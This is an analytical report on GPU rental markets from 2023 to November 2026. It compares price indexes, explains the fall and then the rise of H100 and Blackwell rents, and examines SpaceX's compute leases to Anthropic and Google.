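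Composite indexes use several of these methods. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index that combines the H100 survey with prices collected online and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds. The index mixes short and long rentals, so few customers would pay exactly the index price.

Several publishers have a stake in the market they measure. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals. Ornn runs an exchange for computing capacity, according to theCUBE. Silicon Data supplies the indexes for futures contracts that CME Group, a large American exchange company, is planning. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* reports that CME and several trading firms own shares in Silicon Data. A broker or exchange sees deals that nobody else can see, so these ties may well improve the data. But some publishers and their shareholders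 could also gain from a higher or lower figure, and outsiders can check very little.

### Two H100 prices in October 2026

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for the same week. An index of completed rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October. The median on-demand listing for 12 to 18 October was 29% higher, at $3.53, based on preliminary data from 36 listings at 34 providers.

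Discounts could explain the gap, but so could the way each publisher averages its prices. The transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals, while the median counts every listing equally. In a hypothetical market with no discounts, one marketplace has 40 listings at $2.00 an hour and rents out half of all the hours. Twelve smaller clouds have five listings each at $3.50 an hour and together rent out the other half.

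| Method | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Average of all listings | $2.90 |
| Average of all listings, with each provider capped at 25% | $3.13 |
| Median listing | $3.50 |
| Average weighted by hours rented | $2.75 |

The cap gives each marketplace listing a weight of 0.625 (25 ÷ 40) and each of the others a weight of 1.25 (75 ÷ 60). The median is 27% above the average price customers pay, even though every customer in this example pays the posted price. This gap is almost as large as the real one.

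The two real measures may also cover different products. The transaction index includes only neoclouds and the SXM version of the H100, which suits large clusters. EconoTimes describes the listings in less detail and warns against comparing the two levels directly. The $3.53 figure is probably better for budgeting a short rental at a typical provider, and the $2.74 figure for estimating what neoclouds earn.

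### From scarcity to $1.70

H100 rents were highest in 2023, when companies were rushing to train language models after ChatGPT's release. Cheah recalls in *$2 H100s* that rents started at about $4.70 an hour and went above $8. Cheah runs a company that sells access to AI models and so benefits from cheap GPUs, but SemiAnalysis also shows high prices that year.

| Period | SemiAnalysis composite | On-demand price | One-year contract (middle half of the market) | Midpoint of contract range |
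|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 |
| Q1 2024 | $5.78 | – | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| Q2 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Q4 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| Q2 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $2.25–3.00 | $1.70–2.00 | $1.85 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |

The contract prices assume that the customer pays a quarter of the total in advance. At a 10% cost of capital, this prepayment adds only 1% or 2% to the real cost of a one-year contract.

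The fall looks very different if the starting and final prices come from different parts of the market.

| Comparison | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 peak to one-year contract | $8.00 | $1.70 | 79% |
| Peak to late-2025 list price | $8.00 | $2.85 | 64% |
| Composite in both periods | $6.62 | $2.84 | 57% |
| One-year contract in both periods | $2.98 | $1.70 | 43% |

The 64% figure comes from *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), which places the $8 peak in late 2024. Cheah's date of 2023 is much more likely, because SemiAnalysis puts on-demand rents at about $3 by the end of 2024. Some customers paid $8 for scarce capacity at short notice, but most customers never paid that much.

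Rents may have fallen by more than 43% for some customers. Cheah says that in 2023 providers pressed young AI companies to sign for three to five years at more than $4 an hour and to pay at least half in advance. That price is well above the range in the SemiAnalysis survey, but both accounts could be right if small companies in a hurry paid more than large buyers. For a company that paid $4.00 in 2023 and could sign at $1.70 two years later, the fall was 58%.

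The series agree better over shorter periods. Crosley reports that Silicon Data's H100 index fell 23%, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, the SemiAnalysis composite fell 25% and the midpoint for one-year contracts fell 15%. AI CERTs reports that Silicon Data restated its past figures in December 2025, so its index may now show a slightly different fall.

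### Why H100 rents fell

Most of the decline in contract rents came in 2024. The midpoint for one-year contracts fell by 29% between the first and last quarters of that year, then by another 15% by October 2025. Blackwell chips only began to sell in quantity at the end of 2024, so they cannot have directly caused much of that year's fall. Some customers may, however, have refused long H100 contracts because they expected better chips.

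Delayed H100s were also arriving. In 2023 customers had waited six months or more for their machines, and by the time many of these came online, fewer companies needed them because Meta and other developers had released capable models that anyone could download. A small company could adapt one of these models, usually with no more than four servers, while training a new one would have taken at least 16. Cheah estimated in 2024 that fewer than 50 teams in the world were looking for 16 or more H100 servers to train models, while more than 50 clusters of that size existed.

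Some companies with spare machines were renting them under contracts they still had to pay. Suppose a company has agreed to pay $4.00 an hour per H100 for three years but stops needing its cluster after one year. If it sublets the machines at $1.50, it loses $2.50 an hour on each instead of $4.00. A provider that has to buy new H100s can't match that price for long. In August 2024, Cheah found short rentals of small numbers of H100s for $1 to $2 an hour, when one-year contracts still cost more than $2.

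Resale sites made this capacity easy to find, and new providers kept entering the market. Crosley reports that more than 300 entered in 2025, citing Thunder Compute, which itself rents out GPUs. That count may include very small sellers, since Sarı's price history covers only 86 providers across all kinds of accelerator. But contract rents had already fallen by a third by the end of 2024, so the providers that entered in 2023 and 2024 must have contributed more to the overall fall than later ones.

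Customers who only wanted to run models could also use other chips. Cheah estimates that Nvidia's L40S offered a third of the H100's performance for a fifth of the price, or about 1.7 times as much per dollar. The L40S was a poor substitute for training across many servers, but as demand moved from training to running and adapting models, fewer customers had to pay extra for an H100.

### Amazon's price cuts in June 2025

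Amazon cut its list prices after neocloud rents had been falling for more than a year. It announced the cuts on 5 June 2025, in AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025), and applied them to on-demand rentals from 1 June. (Uptime Intelligence's *Cloud AI price cuts challenge dedicated deployments* (2025) wrongly dates them to July.)

| Amazon machine | Accelerator | Accelerator's launch | Cut in on-demand price |
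|---|---|---|---|
| P4d and P4de | A100 | 2020 | 33% |
| P5 | H100 | 2022 | 44% |
| P5en | H200 | 2023 | 25% |

The largest cut, 45%, applied to customers who committed to rent H100s for a year. A week later, Amazon extended the cuts to SageMaker, its service for building AI models (AWS, *Announcing price reductions for Amazon SageMaker AI GPU-accelerated instances*, 2025).

*Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* attributed the cuts to Amazon's growing scale. A larger company can negotiate lower prices for its servers. But the purchase price of an H100 had fallen far less than Amazon's rent for one, and a discount on new servers doesn't reduce what Amazon had already paid for its A100s. Amazon was probably still buying H200s, so bulk discounts would have lowered its costs most for those, yet it cut their rent the least.

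The same announcement described GPUs as scarce, though scarcity would normally raise prices. Amazon also offered large amounts of on-demand capacity in more places, including H100s in Mumbai, Tokyo and São Paulo. It evidently had spare machines in some regions, whether or not GPUs were scarce in the wider market.

Uptime Intelligence, a data-centre research group, suggests that Amazon cut the price of its older machines to attract more demand as customers moved to its new B200 machines. This probably contributed, but Amazon had begun selling B200 capacity only on 15 May, and only through advance reservations. And if newer chips had been the main reason, the A100, the oldest of the three, would probably have had the largest cut.

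Competition from neoclouds explains the pattern better. Most neoclouds rented out H100s, and Amazon made its largest price cut on that chip. An analyst quoted in GIXtools' *AWS cuts prices of some EC2 Nvidia GPU-accelerated instances* also saw the cuts as targeted price competition. Uptime Intelligence found that hyperscalers usually charged more than neoclouds and that the cuts brought Amazon's prices closer to those of neoclouds. It puts the average price of an H100 machine, across both kinds of provider, at $66 before the cuts and $59 afterwards. It calls these monthly prices, but they are almost certainly hourly prices for a server with eight GPUs, or $8.25 and $7.38 per GPU per hour.

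Those averages are more than twice the neoclouds' on-demand prices at the time, so the hyperscalers' list prices must have been very high. This would also explain why the SemiAnalysis composite, which gives hyperscalers extra weight, fell by 16% between the second quarter and July, while one-year contracts fell by only 5%. Much of the composite's drop probably came from Amazon cutting a list price that few large customers were paying.

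Amazon also had to compete with the option of buying machines instead of renting them. Uptime Intelligence calculated that before the cuts, owning an H100 server was cheaper than renting one if the owner used it at least 33% of the time. After the cuts, that threshold rose to 38%.

### Overcapacity or a fight for market share?

The overcapacity explanation fits the H100 market better than it fits the cloud price war of 2014. SemiAnalysis reports that before late 2025 neoclouds had far more GPUs available than later, and that several would compete for the same contract. They cared more about keeping machines busy than about price, partly because they feared that the next generation of chips would lower rents further. Owners who have already paid for machines that are losing value have good reason to behave this way.

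Still, only part of the market had a surplus. Buyers spent 60% more on accelerators in the second quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, by Epoch AI's estimates. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers were using new capacity as fast as the company could install it, according to Crosley. The largest laboratories wanted much bigger clusters than those small companies were subletting, so there could be too many small H100 clusters and too few large Blackwell ones at the same time. Utilisation figures would show how large the surplus was, but providers did not publish them.

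The market-share explanation accounts for the order of events. The neoclouds, as challengers, cut prices first, and Amazon followed on the product where it faced the most competition. There is less evidence that neoclouds accepted losses so they could charge loyal customers more later. In 2023, when they could choose their customers, they used long contracts to secure high rents. In 2025 they signed one-year contracts at low rents, which left customers free to move a year later. The low prices look more like ordinary competition between owners with spare machines. Amazon may have had a stronger motive to keep customers, especially on SageMaker, where customers build their work around Amazon's own tools.

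### The low point and the full cost of an H100

A $50,000 H100 rented out 80% of the time has a full cost of $1.99 an hour, assuming a five-year life and a 10% return. Under a one-year contract, the customer pays for every hour, which lowers the full cost to $1.62 an hour before staff and maintenance.

The October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour was therefore close to full cost and about 15 times the cost of electricity. The contract rent of $2.98 in the second half of 2023 included a large scarcity premium, and competition then removed nearly all of it. Cheaper hardware explains very little of the $1.28 fall, because the H100's purchase price dropped by about $4,000, which lowers the full cost by only 12 cents an hour.

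However, a company buying an H100 in October 2025 could not count on rents staying at $1.70 for five years. If it expected them to fall steadily by half over that time, it would have needed a starting rent of about $2.10 to earn a 10% return, even if the chip was always rented out. Starting at $1.70, it would have got its money back and earned less than 1% a year. Cheah made the same assumption about falling rents and similarly found that new H100s would lose money below $1.65. Cheah also put the rent needed for a return of just over 10% at $2.85, which seems too high if the costs are the same.

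Owners who had bought early were in a much better position. Suppose a neocloud installed a $50,000 H100 in mid-2023 and rented it out on one-year contracts at the going rate, which was $2.98 an hour at first, $2.30 a year later and $1.85 in July 2025. After paying for electricity, it would have recovered the $50,000 and a 10% annual return by mid-2026. The H100 might still have had years of use left, and even a rent of $1.00 an hour would have been mostly profit from then on.

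## The rise in accelerator rents from October 2025 to November 2026

In October 2025, a one-year H100 contract rented for $1.70 an hour, which barely covered the full cost of the machine. According to SemiAnalysis, most people in the market expected rents to fall further as Blackwell chips arrived. But by March 2026 the one-year price had risen 38% to $2.35, and prices for short rentals of newer chips later rose much more.

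### One-year contracts

Nearly all of the increase in contract rents came in February and March. The monthly figures below are from SemiAnalysis.

| Month | One-year H100 contract (middle half of the market) | Midpoint | On-demand H100 | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| December 2025 | $1.45–2.00 | $1.73 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.81 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
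| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.08 | Sold out | $2.83 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | Sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | Sold out | – |

Owners who had already bought H100s earned the higher rent at no extra cost. The additional 65 cents an hour came to about $5,700 a year per GPU, almost all of it scarcity premium.

Contract terms also became worse for customers. Neoclouds asked for larger upfront payments and chose start dates that suited them. The venture capitalist Tunguz reported that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. Suppose a customer needs H100s for one year but has to sign for three at $2.35 an hour. If it can sublet them at $1.70 for the last two years, it loses 65 cents an hour in each, so the year it needed costs $3.65 an hour rather than the quoted $2.35.

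### Short rentals from spring to autumn

Short-term rents are harder to follow because publishers measure them differently, so the next table compares each price only with an earlier one from the same source. The Ornn prices come from Tunguz, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, and the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

| Chip and source | Earlier price | Later price | Change |
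|---|---|---|---|
| B200, Ornn | $2.31 (early March) | $4.95 (late April) | +114% |
| B200, Ornn | $4.95 (late April) | $6.75 (7 September) | +36% |
| H200, Ornn | About $3.15 (late April) | $4.56 (7 September) | +45% |
| H100, Ornn | $2.69 (early August) | $3.28 (7 September) | +22% |
| A100, Ornn | Not given (1 March) | Not given (1 September) | +20% |
| H200, Amazon reservation | $4.33 (end of 2025) | $5.97 (August) | +38% |
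| H100, Amazon reservation in the US | $5.19 (August) | $5.97 (October) | +15% |

The B200's rent almost tripled in six months, though not steadily. *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that by early August it had been flat for some time. The H100's 22% rise in a month also depends on the dates chosen, because its price moved between about $2.50 and more than $3.00 during those 30 days.

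In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Silicon Data's founder said during 2026 that on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen by 15% to 20% since January for the B200, the H100 and even the A100, which was by then six years old. Ornn's B200 price rose far more than that in March and April alone. The two firms collect different prices, and Li may have been speaking before most of the increase.

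Joining these series into one would be misleading. EconoTimes gave $2.74 for H100 transactions in mid-October, which shows a sharp drop from Ornn's $3.28 in September only if both figures come from the same index. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November, but that does not establish that its rent had risen 41% since September.

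That last report also makes it hard to name a single date for the peak. In the same week, the B300's rent fell to $10.85 while rents for the B200, H200 and H100 rose, even though some providers had begun to cut prices.

### Why posted prices rose less

Indexes built from listings rose much less, by about 26% over the year. SemiAnalysis' composite, which gives extra weight to hyperscalers, did not rise between October and March.

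Many providers did not change their posted prices. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the following list prices per GPU-hour.

| Provider | Earlier H100 price | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda, eight GPUs | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 | +33% |
| Runpod, secure cloud | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 | +21% |
| Nebius | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 | +17% |
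| CoreWeave, eight GPUs | $6.16 (2025) | $6.16 | None |
| Microsoft, one GPU | $6.98 (since March 2024) | $6.98 | None |

The simple average of these five prices rose by only 10%. Only the cheapest providers raised their prices. The two most expensive already charged far more than the going contract rent, so they could wait to raise theirs. CoreWeave's unchanged list price suggests that its reported 20% increase applied to negotiated contracts or to other chips.

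A listing can also show a price when no chips are available at that price, as could happen after on-demand H100s sold out in February. Providers eventually raised their posted prices. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius's October increase was its second in three months.

### Amazon's increases

Amazon's rates for Capacity Blocks, its advance reservations of accelerators, are the exception among hyperscalers' posted prices. Customers book up to eight weeks ahead, for a day to several weeks, and pay in advance. Amazon reviews the rates each quarter based on expected supply and demand. It had lowered them once in 2024 and twice in 2025, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*.

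In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of a machine with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour. InfoQ (2026) reported that the new rates applied in every region where Amazon offered the service. Amazon raised its rates by about another 20% in July, bringing the same machine to $47.76. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the B200 at $12.36 per GPU-hour in August and the B300 at $14.04. Both were far above Ornn's B200 price of $6.75 a few weeks later.

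By October, Amazon had raised its H100 price again, to $5.97 in every region. That was 15% more than in August in American regions and 26% more in London, Tokyo and São Paulo, where Amazon had previously charged less.

The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites* attributes the July increase to expensive memory. That may explain why Amazon could not add machines cheaply, but Amazon had already paid for its H100s and H200s, so the higher rents on those chips were a scarcity premium. Amazon itself cited supply and demand. According to The Next Web, Amazon did not raise the price of its own Trainium chips, although new Trainiums also need high-bandwidth memory.

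Amazon also kept its promise not to raise on-demand prices. An on-demand H100 still cost $6.88 an hour in October, only 15% more than a reserved one. If demand grows and the price stays the same, customers who cannot find an available machine have to wait or go elsewhere. Spot prices could still rise, and in early 2026 SemiAnalysis saw customers competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's spot market.

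### Demand from agents and laboratories

Much of the new demand came from coding agents. An agent usually uses more accelerator time than a chatbot because it works through a task in many steps, reading the results and trying again, often while several other agents run at the same time. SemiAnalysis reports that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later.

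Anthropic's spending on computing also grew. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $3.00 an hour, $10 billion would rent about 1.5 million GPUs around the clock for three months, although some of the money went on other things. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grew fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Both grew faster than the world's raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6 times in a year by Epoch's earlier figure, but part of the growth in spending came from higher rents rather than more machines.

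SemiAnalysis also names image and video generation as a major source of demand in early 2026, because users generate many versions before keeping one. It mentions ByteDance's Seedance and Google's Nano Banana but does not say how many GPUs such services used, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the rise in rents.

Open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 brought in a different group of renters. Ornn found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. In Ornn's sample, renting the hardware to run such a model cost $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens at full utilisation. With savings that large, an open-weight model could still be worth using even after rents had doubled.

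Large laboratories kept their old clusters. SemiAnalysis found tenants renewing contracts at the rate they had first agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases until 2028. Without a renewal, a neocloud that signed a three-year H100 contract in 2023 would normally have got the machines back in 2026 and rented them out again at the going rate. Most providers SemiAnalysis contacted had no H100s or H200s coming off contract, and half were sold out when it looked for as few as 64 GPUs.

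Higher rents did little to reduce demand at first. BCG, a consulting firm, notes that many people paid a flat subscription fee for AI, and that AI companies responded to shortages with usage limits, queues and slower service instead of higher prices. Subscribers therefore had no reason to use less when GPU rents rose, and the AI companies had to pay the difference or limit use.

Tunguz links jumps in the B200's rent to new AI models, and finds that every major release since September 2025 came before or during a jump. This is weak evidence, because companies released major models so often that almost any jump would have fallen close to a release. New models probably raised demand, but the size of the effect cannot be inferred from the dates alone.

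### What held back supply

Buyers were installing more accelerators than ever, but several things limited how quickly they could add them.

Memory became expensive first. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for two common kinds of ordinary memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Flash storage prices also rose steeply. High-bandwidth memory, already the largest part of an accelerator's production cost, rose in price more slowly. Tunguz cites reports of a 20% rise in contract prices for the current type, HBM3e, in June, and a forecast that its successor would double in price in 2027. Manufacturers can switch some production between types of memory, but new factories take years to build.

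Server makers then raised prices by more than their component costs had risen, to protect themselves against further increases. Some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return no longer justified the cost. By this account, customers could not find enough machines to rent in March partly because operators had declined to buy them in January.

Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia also planned to charge over 15% more for systems with Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips from early 2027. The figure, which Nvidia has not published, covers the whole system, including memory, storage and networking.

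A 15% increase would explain only a small part of the rise in rents. A GB200 rack costs $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, so the increase would add about $7,000. To recover that over five years, at a 10% cost of capital and 80% utilisation, the owner would need to charge another 26 cents an hour per GPU. The B200's rent on Ornn's index rose by $4.44 an hour between March and September. Expensive hardware raised rents more by delaying new machines than by adding to their cost.

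Capacity for making and packaging advanced chips was also short. SemiAnalysis points to tight capacity for N3, a TSMC manufacturing process for processors. VEXXHOST, a cloud company, put the wait for a data-centre GPU at 36 to 52 weeks and blamed high-bandwidth memory and packaging. A customer who ordered when rents began rising sharply in February might have received its GPUs between October and the following February, and would still have had to install them.

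| Limit on supply | Sign of shortage in 2026 | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and flash | Some memory at four to five times its price a year earlier | Years for a new factory |
| Chips and packaging | Orders delivered after 36 to 52 weeks | Up to a year for an order, longer for new production lines |
| Installation of Blackwell clusters | Capacity due by August or September already booked in spring | Three to four months from March, if the provider had the chips |
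| Power and electrical equipment | Racks delivered to sites without electricity | Often years for a large grid connection |

Power may have been the tightest limit for the largest buyers. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon was allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, some of them for sites that had no electricity yet. More chips would not have produced any more GPU-hours at those sites. SemiAnalysis found rising prices for gas turbines, which data-centre owners buy to generate their own power, and for space in existing data centres.

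Zitron (2026), a prominent critic of the AI boom, goes much further in *Where're All The AI Chips?* and estimates that more than $200 billion of GPUs were sitting in warehouses. That is more than buyers spent on accelerators in all of 2025, but spending had grown so quickly that it is not impossible. Nvidia's revenue was running at about $39 billion a month by autumn 2026, so $200 billion would accumulate if the average system waited five months between sale and use. That would be a long wait, but slow construction could explain it as easily as weak demand.

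These accounts disagree about whether chips or power were scarcer, but they could both be right for different buyers. Amazon had ordered early and in bulk, so it may have had more chips than it could power, while a small neocloud with a powered building was still waiting for chips. Either shortage left customers with fewer machines to rent.

### Why old chips became more expensive too

A new generation of chips normally lowers the rent on older ones, because customers compare how much work each does per dollar. Suppose a B200 does 2.3 times as much work as an H100, roughly the ratio of their peak 8-bit speeds. A customer who can easily get either should pay no more for an H100 than the B200's rent divided by 2.3. That limit is $1.00 an hour when a B200 rents for $2.31 an hour, and $2.93 when it rents for $6.75.

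The H100 cost $3.28 in September, about 12% above that limit. Some customers probably could not get B200s, and others had work that suited the H100 better. SemiAnalysis notes that training could still be cheaper per unit of work on H100s, while large models ran best on the newest systems. In Sacra's *Capacity constraints drive GPU reservations*, a customer at a robotics company had taken older GPUs or reservations to get enough capacity.

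The B200's lead over the H200 widened from $0.28 an hour in November 2025 to $1.80 in late April 2026, and Tunguz takes this as a sign that older chips were losing value. But the H200's rent then rose by 45% before September, while the B200's rose by 36%, so the H200 went from 64% of the B200's rent to 68%. The gap in dollars widened further, to $2.19, only because both rents were higher.

The A100 figures suggest that higher demand contributed to the rise in rents. Between March and September, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, while the number listed grew by 13%. Customers were therefore renting 37% more A100s (1.13 × 90 ÷ 74), at a price 20% higher. If rents had risen only because owners were withdrawing old machines, customers would have rented fewer. However, the figures cover only on-demand providers that Ornn tracks, so some of the additional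 A100s may have come from long contracts instead of adding to the total in use.

Ornn suggests that open-weight models made old chips more useful. Running one such model at full utilisation, an A100 produced a million tokens for $0.12, compared with $0.27 on an H100, because the A100's rent was so much lower. The measurements came from different software setups, and Ornn does not claim to have shown that open-weight models caused the rise in rents. Rents would have followed the same pattern if customers had turned to old chips because they couldn't find newer ones.

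### Did rising prices feed themselves?

SemiAnalysis argued in early 2026 that the shortage was self-reinforcing. When neoclouds saw rents rising, they rushed to buy hardware before it became more expensive, which made it scarcer and pushed prices up again.

This explains hardware prices better than it explains rents. A neocloud that buys a server early still rents it out, so the purchase reduces the supply left for other buyers but not the supply available to tenants. Rents rise directly only when a tenant holds GPUs it does not use.

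Some tenants evidently did. Cast AI, which sells software for reducing cloud waste, found that companies used only 5% of the GPU capacity they had set aside, according to TechNewsWorld. It argued that each company had good reason to hoard, because waiting times were long and it might not get its GPUs back if it gave them up, but that hoarding made GPUs scarcer for everyone. SemiAnalysis described on-demand customers as similarly reluctant to give up GPUs in early 2026. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that others were worried enough to pay more than the current rate for future capacity.

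The 5% figure comes from Cast AI, which has a commercial interest in finding waste and studied ordinary companies rather than AI laboratories, which rent far more GPUs. Hoarding can also explain a rise in rents only if idle capacity grew. Cast AI found that companies' excess capacity in ordinary processors had risen from 40% to 69% in a year, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*, and excess GPU capacity may have grown too.

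As a rough calculation of the effect of hoarding, suppose tenants hold 10% of all GPUs idle and then release half of them. The share available for use rises from 90% to 95% of the total, which is a 5.6% increase in supply. If rents fall by 2% for every 1% of extra supply, they drop by about 11%, much less than they rose in 2026. But if all the released GPUs went to short-term rental, and that market had previously held only 5% of GPUs, its supply would double. Hoarding could therefore affect the on-demand and spot prices that many indexes follow much more than it affects rents across the whole market.

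The contrary view is that rents rose because of an ordinary shortage, with customers wanting more computing than existed. Amazon's experience fits this view. The company planned to spend $220 billion in 2026 and still expected to fall short of demand (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). By November it had sold most of its large blocks of committed capacity through 2027 and allocated part of 2028 (InfoQ, 2026, *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved*). Customers also had trouble getting ordinary virtual machines on demand, which suggests that the shortage extended beyond accelerators.

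Advance bookings alone don't show whether customers need the machines or are only afraid of missing out, because both kinds of customer sign the same contract. *The GPU Shortage Is Really a Data Efficiency Crisis* (Gupta, 2026) describes customers accepting longer commitments at prices at least 30% higher while Microsoft rationed its Blackwell chips. Such rationing gives every customer a reason to ask for more than it needs.

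The laboratories' use of their capacity is better evidence, and it suggests that the biggest tenants needed what they rented. Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting what they offered because they lacked computing power. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in the spring that the company was giving up projects for this reason, which would be unlikely if it had many idle GPUs. Early ordering probably made the shortage worse for everyone else, especially customers who wanted a few GPUs at short notice.

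Signs of over-ordering appeared at the start of December. Brokers said that some AI startups were quietly reselling capacity they had rented, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, adds that the resale market was still small and that rents for multi-year contracts were falling. One of the sellers was earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Some of the servers were idle only between training runs, as happens in any market where tenants pay by the year and work in bursts. Even so, these tenants chose to resell the capacity in December, when in March they would have had good reason to keep it.

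## SpaceX's leases and price cuts in November 2026

In late November 2026, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell GPUs by 20% to 35%, and that Anthropic would stop renting about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200s. Rents had been rising until a few weeks earlier. SpaceX had been renting out GPUs for only about six months, but it had so many GPUs and so few customers that one customer's decision could change how much capacity was available to everyone else.

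### How SpaceX became a landlord

In early 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models and had built two large clusters, Colossus in Memphis and the newer Colossus II. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that engineers had trouble using Colossus together with two other sites more than ten miles away, because data took too long to travel between them, the network equipment was ageing, and Colossus held several generations of chips. SpaceX moved its training to Colossus II and told investors it wanted to make money from unused capacity, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

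Anthropic signed the first large lease in May, on terms disclosed in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public. Google signed a lease in June. The Next Web reports that Google wanted "bridge capacity" to meet demand for its business AI service. Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs* also reports a smaller lease to Reflection, an AI startup.

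| Tenant | Monthly rent | GPUs | Rent per GPU-hour | Earliest notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May terms | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 | $5.27 | After three months |
| Anthropic, from December | About $3.1 billion | Not disclosed | – | January and March 2027 |
| Google, from October | $920 million | About 110,000 | $11.46 | After 31 December 2026 |
| Reflection, from July | $150 million | Not disclosed | – | Not disclosed |

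The hourly rents are based on a 730-hour month and include the processors, storage and networking that come with the GPUs. Anthropic's average rent was much lower than Google's, probably because most of its GPUs were older. About 30,000 of the roughly 220,000 GPUs in Colossus were GB200s, and the rest were H100s and H200s.

In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic's lease could total $84.5 billion, almost twice the original sum (cited in 龙, *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*). By late October the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion, according to Anthropic's share prospectus (cited in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

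### What a 90-day clause changes

These totals are much less firm than they look, because either side can end the leases on 90 days' notice after an initial period. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it could leave one agreement in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. It would then pay between $12.4 billion and $18.6 billion from the start of December 2026, at most about 15% of the headline figure.

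At any time after the first notice date, SpaceX can count on only 90 days' rent from Google, or about $2.7 billion, whereas a five-year lease at the same rate would commit Google to $55.2 billion. PYMNTS's *Google Agrees to Pay SpaceX $920 Million Monthly for AI Compute* reports that Google could also have ended the lease, or paid less, if SpaceX had delivered the GPUs more than a month late.

The notice clause determines who bears the loss when rents change. Suppose a customer pays $12 an hour per GPU and the going rent drops to $8 a year later. With four years left on a fixed five-year lease, the customer would overpay by about $140,000 per GPU. If it could leave on 90 days' notice, it would overpay by about $8,600. If the going rent rose to $16 instead, the landlord could give notice and find a tenant who would pay more. Rents under leases with this clause can therefore follow the market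 within months, while the rent on a fixed five-year lease stays the same unless both sides agree to change it.

Most neoclouds could not borrow on these terms, but Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX could accept the risk partly because the rent was so high. At $11.46 an hour, a GPU that is always rented out brings in about $100,000 a year. On Epoch AI's estimates, a new Blackwell site costs about $79,000 per GPU, which the owner would recover in ten months. At $3.00 an hour, that would take more than three years, and the owner would need a longer commitment from its tenant.

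SpaceX also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity because such capacity was scarce. The 50,000 H200s are the first large test of that claim.

### The November cuts

SemiAnalysis did not publish its note, and neither company had confirmed the contents by 27 November, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The fullest account is a report by the Chinese news service Cailianshe, which SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, reposted. It gives the following prices per GPU-hour:

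- SpaceX cut small Blackwell clusters from about $15.00–15.50 to $10–12, roughly what large tenants such as Anthropic and Google paid.
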